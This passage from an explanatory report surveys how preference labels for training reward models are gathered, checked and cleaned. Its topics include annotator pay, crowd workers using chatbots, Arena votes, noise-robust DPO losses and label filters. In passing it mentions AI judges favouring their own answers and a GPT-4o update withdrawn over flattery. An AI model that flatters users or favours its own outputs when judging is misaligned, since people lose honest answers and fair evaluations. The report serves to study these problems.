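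Finding such pairs for a subjective task takes effort. Scale AI faced this problem when it collected preferences for OpenAI's early work on GPT-2. OpenAI needed the labels too quickly for labelers to check each other's answers, so Scale AI built a system that automatically found test items to mix in with the real ones.

### Paying for careful work

Suppose an annotator gets 100 repeated pairs. The buyer could pay a $100 bonus for making the same choice on at least 90 of them, or pay $1 for each consistent pair. Someone who is 95% consistent already has about a 99% chance of the bonus, so improving to 98% would add only about $1 to their expected pay, compared with $3 under per-pair payment. The bonus also gives an annotator far below the threshold little reason to improve, since a small improvement would still leave them unlikely to earn it.

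Liu and colleagues analyze both schemes with a model in which the buyer sets the pay and annotators then decide how careful to be. They compare the results with an ideal arrangement in which the buyer can observe carefulness directly. With n checked pairs, the buyer's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to

1 ÷ √(n log n) for a single bonus

1 ÷ n for pay that rises steadily with the score

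Going from 100 checked pairs to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about 44% of its previous size with the bonus, but to 25% with steadily rising pay. In this model, no other payment scheme can shrink the loss faster than 1 ÷ n, although another scheme could have a smaller loss at a given number of checks.

These are mathematical results, supported by simulations on real preference data. Liu and colleagues did not test the schemes on working annotators, who might respond in ways the model leaves out. Paying for consistency gives people a reason to remember their earlier choices or adopt a simple rule such as picking the longer answer. Keeping the repeats well apart and swapping the order of the answers would make it harder to rely on memory, and withholding the extra pay from anyone who fails the known-answer pairs would discourage simple rules.

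The model also assumes that annotators dislike uncertain pay. That seems realistic for people who depend on the income, and is a reason to combine a decent base rate with a modest quality bonus. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad ratings. Appeals also help the buyer, because an annotator who disagrees with a reviewer may have found a mistake in the instructions.

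### Late deliveries, chatbot labels and mistaken instructions

Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to provide contracted data until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Others listed companies they had never worked with as customers, and said they "didn't know how that happened" when challenged. He does not name the vendors, so there are no replies to compare with his account. A buyer can limit its risk by paying for each batch only after accepting it and reserving the right to stop after the trial.

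Annotators may also submit careless work or pass the task to a chatbot. If they use a chatbot, the buyer pays for human preferences but trains on the chatbot's. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines allowed annotators to use a search engine but banned them from copying AI-generated text, and both vendors took steps to stop annotators from using language models.

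Labels that annotators get from a chatbot are harder to catch than random clicking, because a chatbot will probably give the same verdict on a repeated pair, pass the easy known-answer checks and write a plausible reason for its choice. A reviewer could look for explanations that share phrasing across annotators, or for long answers judged in a few seconds. Neither is proof, since some people work fast and annotators may borrow wording from the guidelines. A short live session in which the annotator explains a few choices would be a fairer basis for removing someone.

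Even careful, honest annotators will produce the wrong data if the instructions ask for it. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because Ouyang and colleagues "really care about" truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI deliberately put helpfulness first in training, leaving for later the difficult design decisions involved in training a model to refuse some requests.

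A labeler who correctly follows the training instructions could choose a useful answer to a dangerous request over a polite refusal. Other labelers would agree, reviewers would approve the label, and the labeler would make the same choice again, so these checks would not reveal a problem with the instructions. Before the buyer orders a full batch, its own researchers should apply the instructions to some prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, and check that the winning answers are ones they want the model to give.

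## Controlling the quality of crowd-sourced judgments

A developer that collects judgments from a crowd has no vendor to correct annotators or replace a faulty batch, so it has to do more of the checking itself. How much it can check depends on the crowd. It can get to know paid workers over several months, but a visitor to a voting site may vote only once.

### How Anthropic chose its crowd workers

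For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues recruited experienced US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so the team assessed only those, judging how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not which answers they chose. The team kept the best of them and added others from Upwork to form a regular group of about 30, with whom it discussed difficult cases every day on Slack.

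About half the group came from MTurk and half from Upwork, but the MTurk workers produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic paid the MTurk workers per task, which encouraged quick conversations, and paid the Upwork workers by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations with hourly pay.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was much easier to spot-check. When they later labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.26 if both sides chose each answer equally often. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other more often, but Anthropic gave its workers more freedom to interpret the task. The Anthropic researchers also suspected that the comparisons in their sample were unusually hard.

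The usual checks did not suit this project. Each worker wrote their own conversation, so the researchers could not easily insert pairs with known answers. They tried having workers review each other's choices, but people who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their comparisons were harder. They also considered scoring workers on how well they reviewed other people's conversations. Those scores did not match the researchers' own spot-checks of writing, which is weak evidence against the assumption that good writers are good judges.

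Workers had particular trouble with factual errors. The instructions told them to be suspicious of web links and never to reward a false claim, but they often preferred answers with links that did not work. Dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to check, so workers probably missed many subtler ones.

### Chatbots in crowd work

Some crowd workers give their tasks to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that MTurk workers used one for 33% to 46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a site for research studies. They trained a program to recognize chatbot-written summaries and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had submitted one.

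They then divided another 720 workers at random among nine versions of the task. The estimated rate of chatbot use was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image, which workers could not copy as text. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was of little use. Of the 31 workers whose summaries showed near-certain signs of one, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

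The chatbot summaries also kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for the human summaries. A developer that rewarded workers for good summaries would therefore have rewarded chatbot use. The chatbot summaries were much more alike, so the developer would have lost some of the variety it wanted from a crowd.

These rates are for writing tasks. Workers may have less reason to use a chatbot when they only have to click on the better of two answers, though it could still save them from reading two long answers. The 2023 rates may also be out of date. Chatbots were already learning to read images when Veselovsky and colleagues published their results, which makes the image trick less useful.

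Chatbots are also strongly biased towards their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer them 70% more often than people do.

### Volunteers who check each other

OpenAssistant could not withhold pay from careless contributors, because they were volunteers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how the project had them check each other instead:

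1. A volunteer writes an opening prompt, and several others check that it is suitable.
2. Volunteers write alternative replies. Others flag spam and breaches of the guidelines, and rate the replies for qualities such as helpfulness.
3. Several volunteers rank the replies to each prompt, and the project merges their rankings with a voting rule that gives priority to the largest majorities.

The system automatically removed messages that several people had flagged as spam, while moderators reviewed other breaches. Contributors earned points for completing tasks, earned more if others ranked their replies highly, and could lose points for spam. A "Trollboard" listed the users with the most reports, down-votes and negative labels, which helped a few moderators find the worst accounts among thousands of volunteers.

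The points encouraged people to write good replies more than to rank them carefully. Someone who ranked at random might be outvoted but would probably not appear on the Trollboard, which counted complaints about a person's contributions. A small number of very active volunteers also produced a large share of the dataset.

People wrote most of the replies as well as the prompts. Only 8,576 of the 161,443 messages were synthetic, so most of the rankings compare one person's writing with another's. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn little about judging the mistakes that language models make. The project also released the messages it had removed as spam, so a developer can check whether the volunteers removed anything useful.

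### Blind votes on Arena

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or AI company, since an answer that begins "I'm Claude" would reveal the model. These rules reduce the influence of brand reputation on votes, although a regular visitor may still recognize a model by its style.

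To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, and two weaker models. The students looked up factual claims and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with visitors 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the weaker model, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between these rates to visitors making mistakes or overlooking false claims.

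The agreement with visitors is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Against the weaker model Llama 2 13B, it won 81.2% of the time with visitors and 89.4% with one of the students. Ignoring ties, two people voting independently at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, and this student and the visitors agreed 72.8% of the time. The test shows that visitors as a group recognized the stronger model, but not that a single vote is reliable.

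*VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, provides a better test because it compared many pairs of models. On 100 battles, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (77%). But a developer that trains on Arena votes usually has only one vote per conversation, so it cannot reduce errors by taking a majority.

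### Careless votes and matters of taste

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes three kinds of poor vote. *Careless* votes come from people who click without much thought, *adversarial* votes from people trying to promote a particular model, and *arbitrary* votes from people who judge honestly but have no clear basis for preferring either answer.

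Zhao and colleagues tested how careless votes affect rankings, using a public Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes covering 64 models. They treated the original votes as correct, replaced some with random ones and ranked the models again. Replacing 10% of the votes moved models by up to five places. However, they examined only three models, which together appeared in less than 10% of the data, and a model with few votes can easily change rank. They also could not estimate how many of Arena's real votes are careless. They warn that deliberate manipulation could distort the rankings too, and that existing safeguards may not prevent it.

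Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like careful votes on questions where people disagree. If careful people are evenly split over which of two poems is better, two careful voters will agree half the time, and someone who flips a coin will agree with a careful voter just as often. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students assess answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the quality they were judging. A filter based on agreement would have treated these careful students as unreliable.

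Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at a voter's whole record. People who disagree about particular answers often still agree on which models are better overall, so someone whose votes show no preference for stronger models may be clicking at random. Chiang and colleagues had already tried a similar test, which compares each of a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models and flags the visitor if the votes are too unusual taken together. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of 25 visitors whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and one of 25 who seemed normal. But most Arena visitors vote too rarely to leave a useful record.

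### Estimating how carefully product users choose

Regular users of a product leave longer records and are well placed to judge answers to their own questions. But nobody pays them to choose carefully, and the company cannot easily give them pairs with known answers, or repeat earlier pairs, without interrupting their work. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate users' reliability from ordinary use.

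ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li suggest taking the answers from two different models, A and B, where A is usually better. Attentive users should then choose A more often than careless ones. The method has four steps:

1. The company shows each user a series of these comparisons and records how often the user chooses A.
2. Experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ, the share in which an attentive person would prefer A.
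3. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's choices to estimate that person's attentiveness, η. It repeats the two calculations until the estimates settle.
4. The company trains only on the choices of users whose estimated attentiveness is high enough.

The calculation assumes that

chance of choosing A = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where η, as in Liu and colleagues' model of paid annotators, is the share of comparisons a person judges carefully. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74% of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 chooses it about 55% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, that is about 37 choices of A against 27. A cutoff at 33 would misclassify fewer than a tenth of either group. Over five comparisons, the expected difference is only one choice, so the method would be of little use for occasional users.

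The expert labels in step 2 matter because the users' choices alone cannot determine both unknowns. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless with μ = 1.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the "attentive" choices, and the rest were random. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, either on all the choices or only on those from the 80% of users estimated to be most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original on prompts from UltraFeedback.

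| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users kept | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter helped when the models differed in quality but had no effect when one model wrote both answers. In three further tests, with other prompts or a different mix of users, it raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. Cai and Li recommend a moderate gap in quality between the models. A wide gap makes careless users easier to spot, but the weaker answers can be so poor that the model learns little from them.

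The main weakness of this evidence is that all the simulated attentive users had the same taste. Some real users may prefer the weaker model for good reasons, perhaps because it gives shorter answers. Others may ask only simple questions that both models answer well. The method could mistake either group for careless users, and removing them would change the prompt mix as well as the labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts before comparing them, which should help with simple questions but not with unusual tastes.

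Like a repeat test, the method can also be fooled by someone who always picks the longer answer, if model A usually writes more.

### Adjusting for style and factual errors

Arena's *style control* estimates how much length and formatting affect votes, so that a model does not rank higher just because it writes more. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, with length as the only feature,

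log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × length gap

where the length gap could be the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the estimated effect of length. Suppose two models are equally strong, γ is 1, and A writes 600 words to B's 200. The length gap is 0.5, so A wins about 62% of the votes. Without the extra term, the calculation would treat A as the stronger model. Similar terms can cover headings, lists and bold text.

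Style control cannot show why people preferred longer answers. Some voters may be impressed by length itself, while others may prefer a long answer because it covers an important exception. In the second case, removing the whole effect of length would penalize a model for being more thorough. Style control also misses any feature it does not measure, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

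In July 2026, Arena added an adjustment for factual accuracy to its text and search leaderboards. It acknowledged that votes may not reflect accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. The adjustment, which is off by default, ranks models by a weighted combination of human preference and the correctness of the claims in their answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible sources on the internet.

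This only partly addresses a weakness that both Chiang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found in crowd judgments. Online sources may not be enough to check a claim about a contract that a visitor pasted into the chat, and an answer can leave out a crucial warning without stating anything false. The ranking also depends on how much weight Arena gives to accuracy, so a popular model could still outrank a more accurate one. Arena sells comparison tests to AI companies and has an interest in people trusting its rankings, so independent tests of both adjustments would be useful.

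Both adjustments change the models' scores but not the votes. If a visitor chose a long answer with an invented statistic, a developer who downloads the data will still find that answer marked as preferred. To correct the label, the developer would have to check the answer or pay someone to judge the pair again.

### Rising standards among voters

Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models with fixed versions, so that model updates would not cause changes in the votes.

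The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts do not seem to explain much of this increase. It was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points for easy prompts in English. Different people joining the site does not fully explain it either. Individual voters who appeared over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although the study identified voters by internet address, which several people may share. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

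Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. That share had fallen during 2023, but Arena had far fewer votes then, so those figures are less certain.

A developer can therefore pool A-or-B choices from different months of 2024 with some confidence, at least as far as voters' standards are concerned. But Chen and colleagues measured only how often people chose the stronger model, and voters' tastes could have changed without affecting that figure. For example, voters could have become less impressed by long answers and more impressed by neat formatting.

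"Both are bad" votes are harder to pool. If a developer used them to decide which answers were good enough to train on, it might keep an answer from 2023 and reject an equally good one from 2024. The same could happen with a thumbs up or down in a product, since users are also judging one answer against a personal standard. Chen and colleagues did not study product feedback, however.

Discarding the "both are bad" votes only partly solves the problem. As voters became stricter, the share who picked a winner between the same two models fell by 1.62 percentage points a month. A dataset of A-or-B choices from 2023 will therefore include more pairs in which a later voter would have rejected both answers. The labels may still be right about which answer is better, but a developer that wants to avoid training on poor answers should recheck the older pairs.

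A developer can estimate how much voters' standards have changed by continuing to show them a few fixed models. Suppose the rejection rate rises from 15% to 25% for the developer's own model and by 8 points for the fixed models. Stricter voters then probably account for about 8 of the 10 points. When Chen and colleagues made this kind of correction for 18 fixed models, using only votes on pairs that did not include the model being corrected, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

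A developer should correct for the change in standards when checking whether a model has become worse, but give more weight to recent judgments when trying to meet current users' expectations. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters two separate questions each time, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a developer can use the choices without also adopting an old standard of what is good enough. Their data end in August 2024, so a developer would need to check newer votes separately.

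## Training on labels that are still noisy or biased

Even after screening and review, a large dataset will contain some bad labels. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous labels at 20% to 40%, whether the annotators were people or language models. The damage these labels do depends on whether the errors are random or mostly favor the same kind of answer.

### Random errors and shared biases

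Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but a random 20% of labels record the opposite of what the annotator wanted. The share of labels favoring A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share p corresponds to a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 2.20 for 90% and 1.05 for 74%, so the reward model learns less than half the true gap but still ranks A first. If ε is the share of labels that are the wrong way round (the *flip rate*), then

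share of labels for A − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (share of people who prefer A − ½)

The majority therefore stays on the right side as long as ε is below one half.

With 20% of labels flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of them, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39. An answer that 99% of people prefer should lead by 4.60 but leads by only 1.35. In RLHF, the smaller gap weakens the push on the policy to move away from its starting point, even where people's preferences are very clear.

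Now suppose 30% of judges always pick the longer answer, and 40% of the others prefer it after reading both. The longer answer's share of labels is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%

The reward model should score the longer answer 0.41 below the shorter one, but it learns to score it 0.32 above. More labels will not help, because they make it more likely that the majority favors the longer answer.

The vote share does not show which kind of error is present. If 40% of the labels in the first example were flipped at random, A would also end up with 58%, but in that case the majority would be right.

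Bias reverses close comparisons most easily. If 40% of careful judges prefer the longer answer, it wins a majority once about 17% of all judges pick it regardless of quality. If only 10% of careful judges prefer it, about 44% of all judges would have to be biased this way. Close comparisons become more common as models improve, so the same bias can reverse more rankings in later batches.

Most datasets probably contain both random and systematic errors. *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes of bad labels. Accidental clicks are roughly random, but people who misunderstand an instruction tend to make the same mistake each time.

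Random errors can also do more harm than this arithmetic suggests, because the arithmetic assumes there are enough labels for the errors to average out. *ROPO* cites a finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate may cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study the more realistic case of training for a limited number of steps and describe how performance on new data declines as noise increases.

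### Two corrections for random errors

Two changes to the DPO loss are meant to deal with random errors. Both combine the usual loss for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed label:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(recorded) + ε × L(reversed)

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

The smoothed version is called *label smoothing*, or conservative DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the robust version and proved that it is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels.

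The proof is short. Suppose the correct label is A, and write L(A) and L(B) for the usual losses under each label. The dataset records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

{(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] + ε × [(1 − ε)L(B) − εL(A)]} ÷ (1 − 2ε)

The L(B) terms cancel, which leaves L(A) × [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ÷ (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, the result is L(A).

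In the first example, where 74% of the labels favor A, the losses lead to very different gaps.

| Loss | Share for A that the loss aims at | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed, ε = 20% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust, ε = 20% | 90% | 2.20 |

The robust loss recovers the true gap, while smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing does not correct label errors, but it can still limit overconfidence. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large model can memorize that label and keep widening the gap. With ε at 20%, the smoothed loss starts to rise again once the gap passes 1.39, which discourages further widening.

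Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses by training a small model, GPT-2 large, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They took the correct labels for 10,000 training pairs from a sentiment classifier, then flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the classifier's average score for the completed reviews.

| Method | Clean labels | Noisy labels, standard loss | Noisy, smoothed | Noisy, robust |
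|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse but helped when the team trained a separate reward model. The robust loss did best with both methods, but the test favored it because the errors exactly matched its assumptions.

The true flip rate in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is unknown, so the team tried values from 10% to 40% for the robust loss, and 10% worked best. With Llama 2 7B, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2% with the robust loss, 45.8% with the standard loss and 39.2% with smoothing, as judged by GPT-4. The team also used 10% for smoothing, which might have done better with its own setting.

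### Choosing the flip rate

The robust loss requires a flip rate below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. In theory developers know the flip rate, but in practice they have to try several values and compare the results on held-out labels, which may also be noisy.

Overestimating the noise rate is riskier than underestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the robust loss has a target of 80% for A, which is closer to the truth than no correction. If the developer assumes 30%, the target is an impossible 110%, and training will widen the gap without limit.

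The disagreement rate between annotators also overestimates the flip rate, because a mistake by either person can cause a disagreement. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on about 27% of pairs, but a flip rate of only about 16% would produce that much disagreement if the errors were random. If some of the disagreements were real differences of opinion, the flip rate would be even lower.

Even a loss function that corrects perfectly for label noise cannot recover the information lost to it. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training on noisy labels takes roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean ones, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A developer with very noisy labels may therefore gain more from improving annotation than from improving the loss function. Cutting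 the flip rate from 40% to 20% would help about as much as collecting nine times as many labels.

Neither loss can fix a shared bias. In the example with the longer answer, a robust loss set to 20% would treat the 58% share as 63% and widen the wrong gap from 0.32 to 0.55. To correct the labels, the developer would need to know that 30% of judges always pick the longer answer. It could then calculate the careful judges' share as (0.58 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 = 40%. Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment to its rankings.

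### Giving clear preferences more weight

Both corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but annotators are more likely to slip when two answers are close. For Llama 2, Meta used its annotators' four grades of preference strength to add a *margin*, m, to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − m)

With the margin, the chosen answer must outscore the rejected one by more to reach the same loss. Meta tried a small margin, from 1 for the strongest preferences down to 0 for the weakest, and a large one, from 3 to 0. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on test pairs.

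| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin affected accuracy much less than the strength of the preference did. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar answers, so low accuracy on near-ties does not necessarily mean the model is bad. Meta considered the clear cases more important for improving the chat model.

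A large margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores.

A margin can also reduce the extra influence of mistaken labels. In the earlier example about the moons of Mars, the correct label pushed the gap with a strength of 0.27 and the mistaken one with 0.73. A margin of 3 raises these to 0.88 and 0.98, so the two are much closer. But the margin depends on the annotators' own grades, so an annotator who likes long answers may mark a longer one as "significantly better" and give the bias more weight.

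### Finding bad labels with ten reward models

Many datasets record only which answer won. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a report from Fudan University, estimated the strength of each preference in Anthropic's data from the scores of reward models:

1. They trained ten reward models on the same labels, in a different random order each time.
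2. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models.
3. They treated pairs with averages well above zero as clear preferences, pairs near zero as ambiguous, and pairs below zero as probable errors.

About 25% of the training pairs had averages below zero, even though the models had trained on those labels. One ambiguous pair, with an average of 0.0027, followed a request for an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. By contrast, an answer that refused to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 points higher than one that supplied an address.

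The team also sorted a separate validation set by average score into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge it. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 95.6% of the time in the highest-scoring group, 54.4% where average scores were near zero, and 16.4% in the lowest-scoring group.

Next, they trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. On the validation set, models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths improved the models considerably. The highest tenth did not produce the best model on its own, apparently because the preferences were so obvious that the model learned superficial patterns. Smoothing the labels in that tenth helped.

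Finally, the team trained reward models on the full dataset after flipping or smoothing the suspect labels. Reinforcement learning was more stable with these models. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting chatbots to be much better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests.

The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4. The reward models trained without cleaning scored higher on the validation set with the original human labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the annotators' noise, which is plausible because the models' results fluctuated on the GPT-4 labels. But the results could also mean that cleaning moved the reward models away from the annotators' preferences and towards GPT-4's.

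### Human checks and AI labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI collected 40 million public preference pairs, cleaned them with human guidance, and kept 26 million for training.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, people carefully checked some of the labels. The team tested its current reward model against these labels to find pairs the model got wrong or was unsure about. It then looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. Several language models labeled these similar pairs after seeing related examples that people had already judged. The team trained the next reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human labels.

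The second stage used no new human judgments. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, the team used the language models to determine the label. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to find other labels worth keeping.

To find out what made the human checks useful, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time. They trained a reward model on the starting data plus each checked set.

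| Training data | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| Plus pairs checked with only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus pairs checked with AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus pairs checked under the full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 3.2-point gain is therefore the difference between a reward model trained only on the starting data and one also trained on pairs that people checked using the full procedure. It does not show how human labels compare with AI labels, or isolate the benefit of the tools and notes. The 2.8-point difference between the first and last kinds of check is a better measure of that benefit.

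Before the annotators started, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided checking could be chance. The 2.8-point difference is much less likely to be chance. The full procedure required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims, have an AI assistant run code, and make the final decision themselves. The result supports giving annotators good tools more than relying on their unaided judgment.

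In a separate experiment, filtering by language models without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1 points. In a test on an early version of the dataset, a model trained with 12 million additional uncleaned pairs did no better than the model trained on the starting data.

Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the main 8-billion-parameter model's average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

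### What filters remove

When a reward model disagrees with a label, either one could be wrong. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used an independent reward model to check five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the labels came from people and some, as in UltraFeedback, from GPT-4.

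Agreement of 70% to 80% with someone else's labels is fairly high, given that Meta's reward model matched only 63.2% of new labels from the same annotation project it had trained on. The remaining 20% to 30% is therefore not an error rate. Djuhera and colleagues themselves suggest that some of the choices may have been arbitrary or between nearly identical answers.

Filters can also change the prompt mix. The team built a new dataset from the five, at first keeping only pairs with a well-written prompt, a high-scoring chosen answer and a label that the reward model supported. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the filtered data. In TuluDPO, the largest source, they made up either 48.6% or 38%, as the paper gives both figures. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse at following instructions, code and one of two mathematics tests when trained on the filtered data than when trained on TuluDPO,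 though its average across all tests was slightly higher. The team then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and 3,000 pairs from two categories that the filter had cut back, requests for information and reasoning. The model trained on this larger dataset did better than the one trained on TuluDPO at following instructions, mathematics and code.

A more serious objection is that filters may erase minority preferences. For example, a filter might take 100 labels on very similar pairs and reverse every label that goes against the majority. The table shows this case for the two examples from the start of the section.

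| Example | Labels the filter reverses | Mistakes corrected | Real preferences erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| 30% always pick the longer answer | 42 | 0 | 42 |

If the errors are random, the filter corrects more labels than it spoils, but it also removes the preferences of the 10% who prefer B. If the labels are biased toward length, every label it reverses came from someone who had read both answers and preferred the shorter one. Real filters are less extreme, because reward models also use the prompt and content, and a developer can change only the labels with the lowest scores. But they can still remove minority preferences and careful judgments, and using ten reward models does not prevent this if all ten learned the bias from the same labels.

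*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that training a reliable reward model requires a reliable way to learn from possibly noisy preference data. Skywork partly avoids this circularity by training one of its filters only on human-checked labels, though that filter will still learn those annotators' tastes. The evidence for all three cleaning methods comes mainly from benchmarks and AI judges, which are unlikely to show whether a minority preference has disappeared.

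A developer can check a filter before applying it by having new annotators judge a few hundred of the pairs whose labels it would reverse, without showing them the original choice. If they agree with the filter 85% of the time, most of the changes are probably corrections. If they split evenly, the pairs are more likely near-ties or matters of taste, and the developer should keep the original labels or give them less weight.

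The developer should also compare how often the filter reverses different kinds of labels. A filter that reverses 25% of all labels but 45% of those favoring the shorter answer may have learned a length bias. The annotators who check these reversals should come from a different group or have clearer instructions, since people who share the bias would approve the changes.

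## Comparing data sources by the reward models they produce

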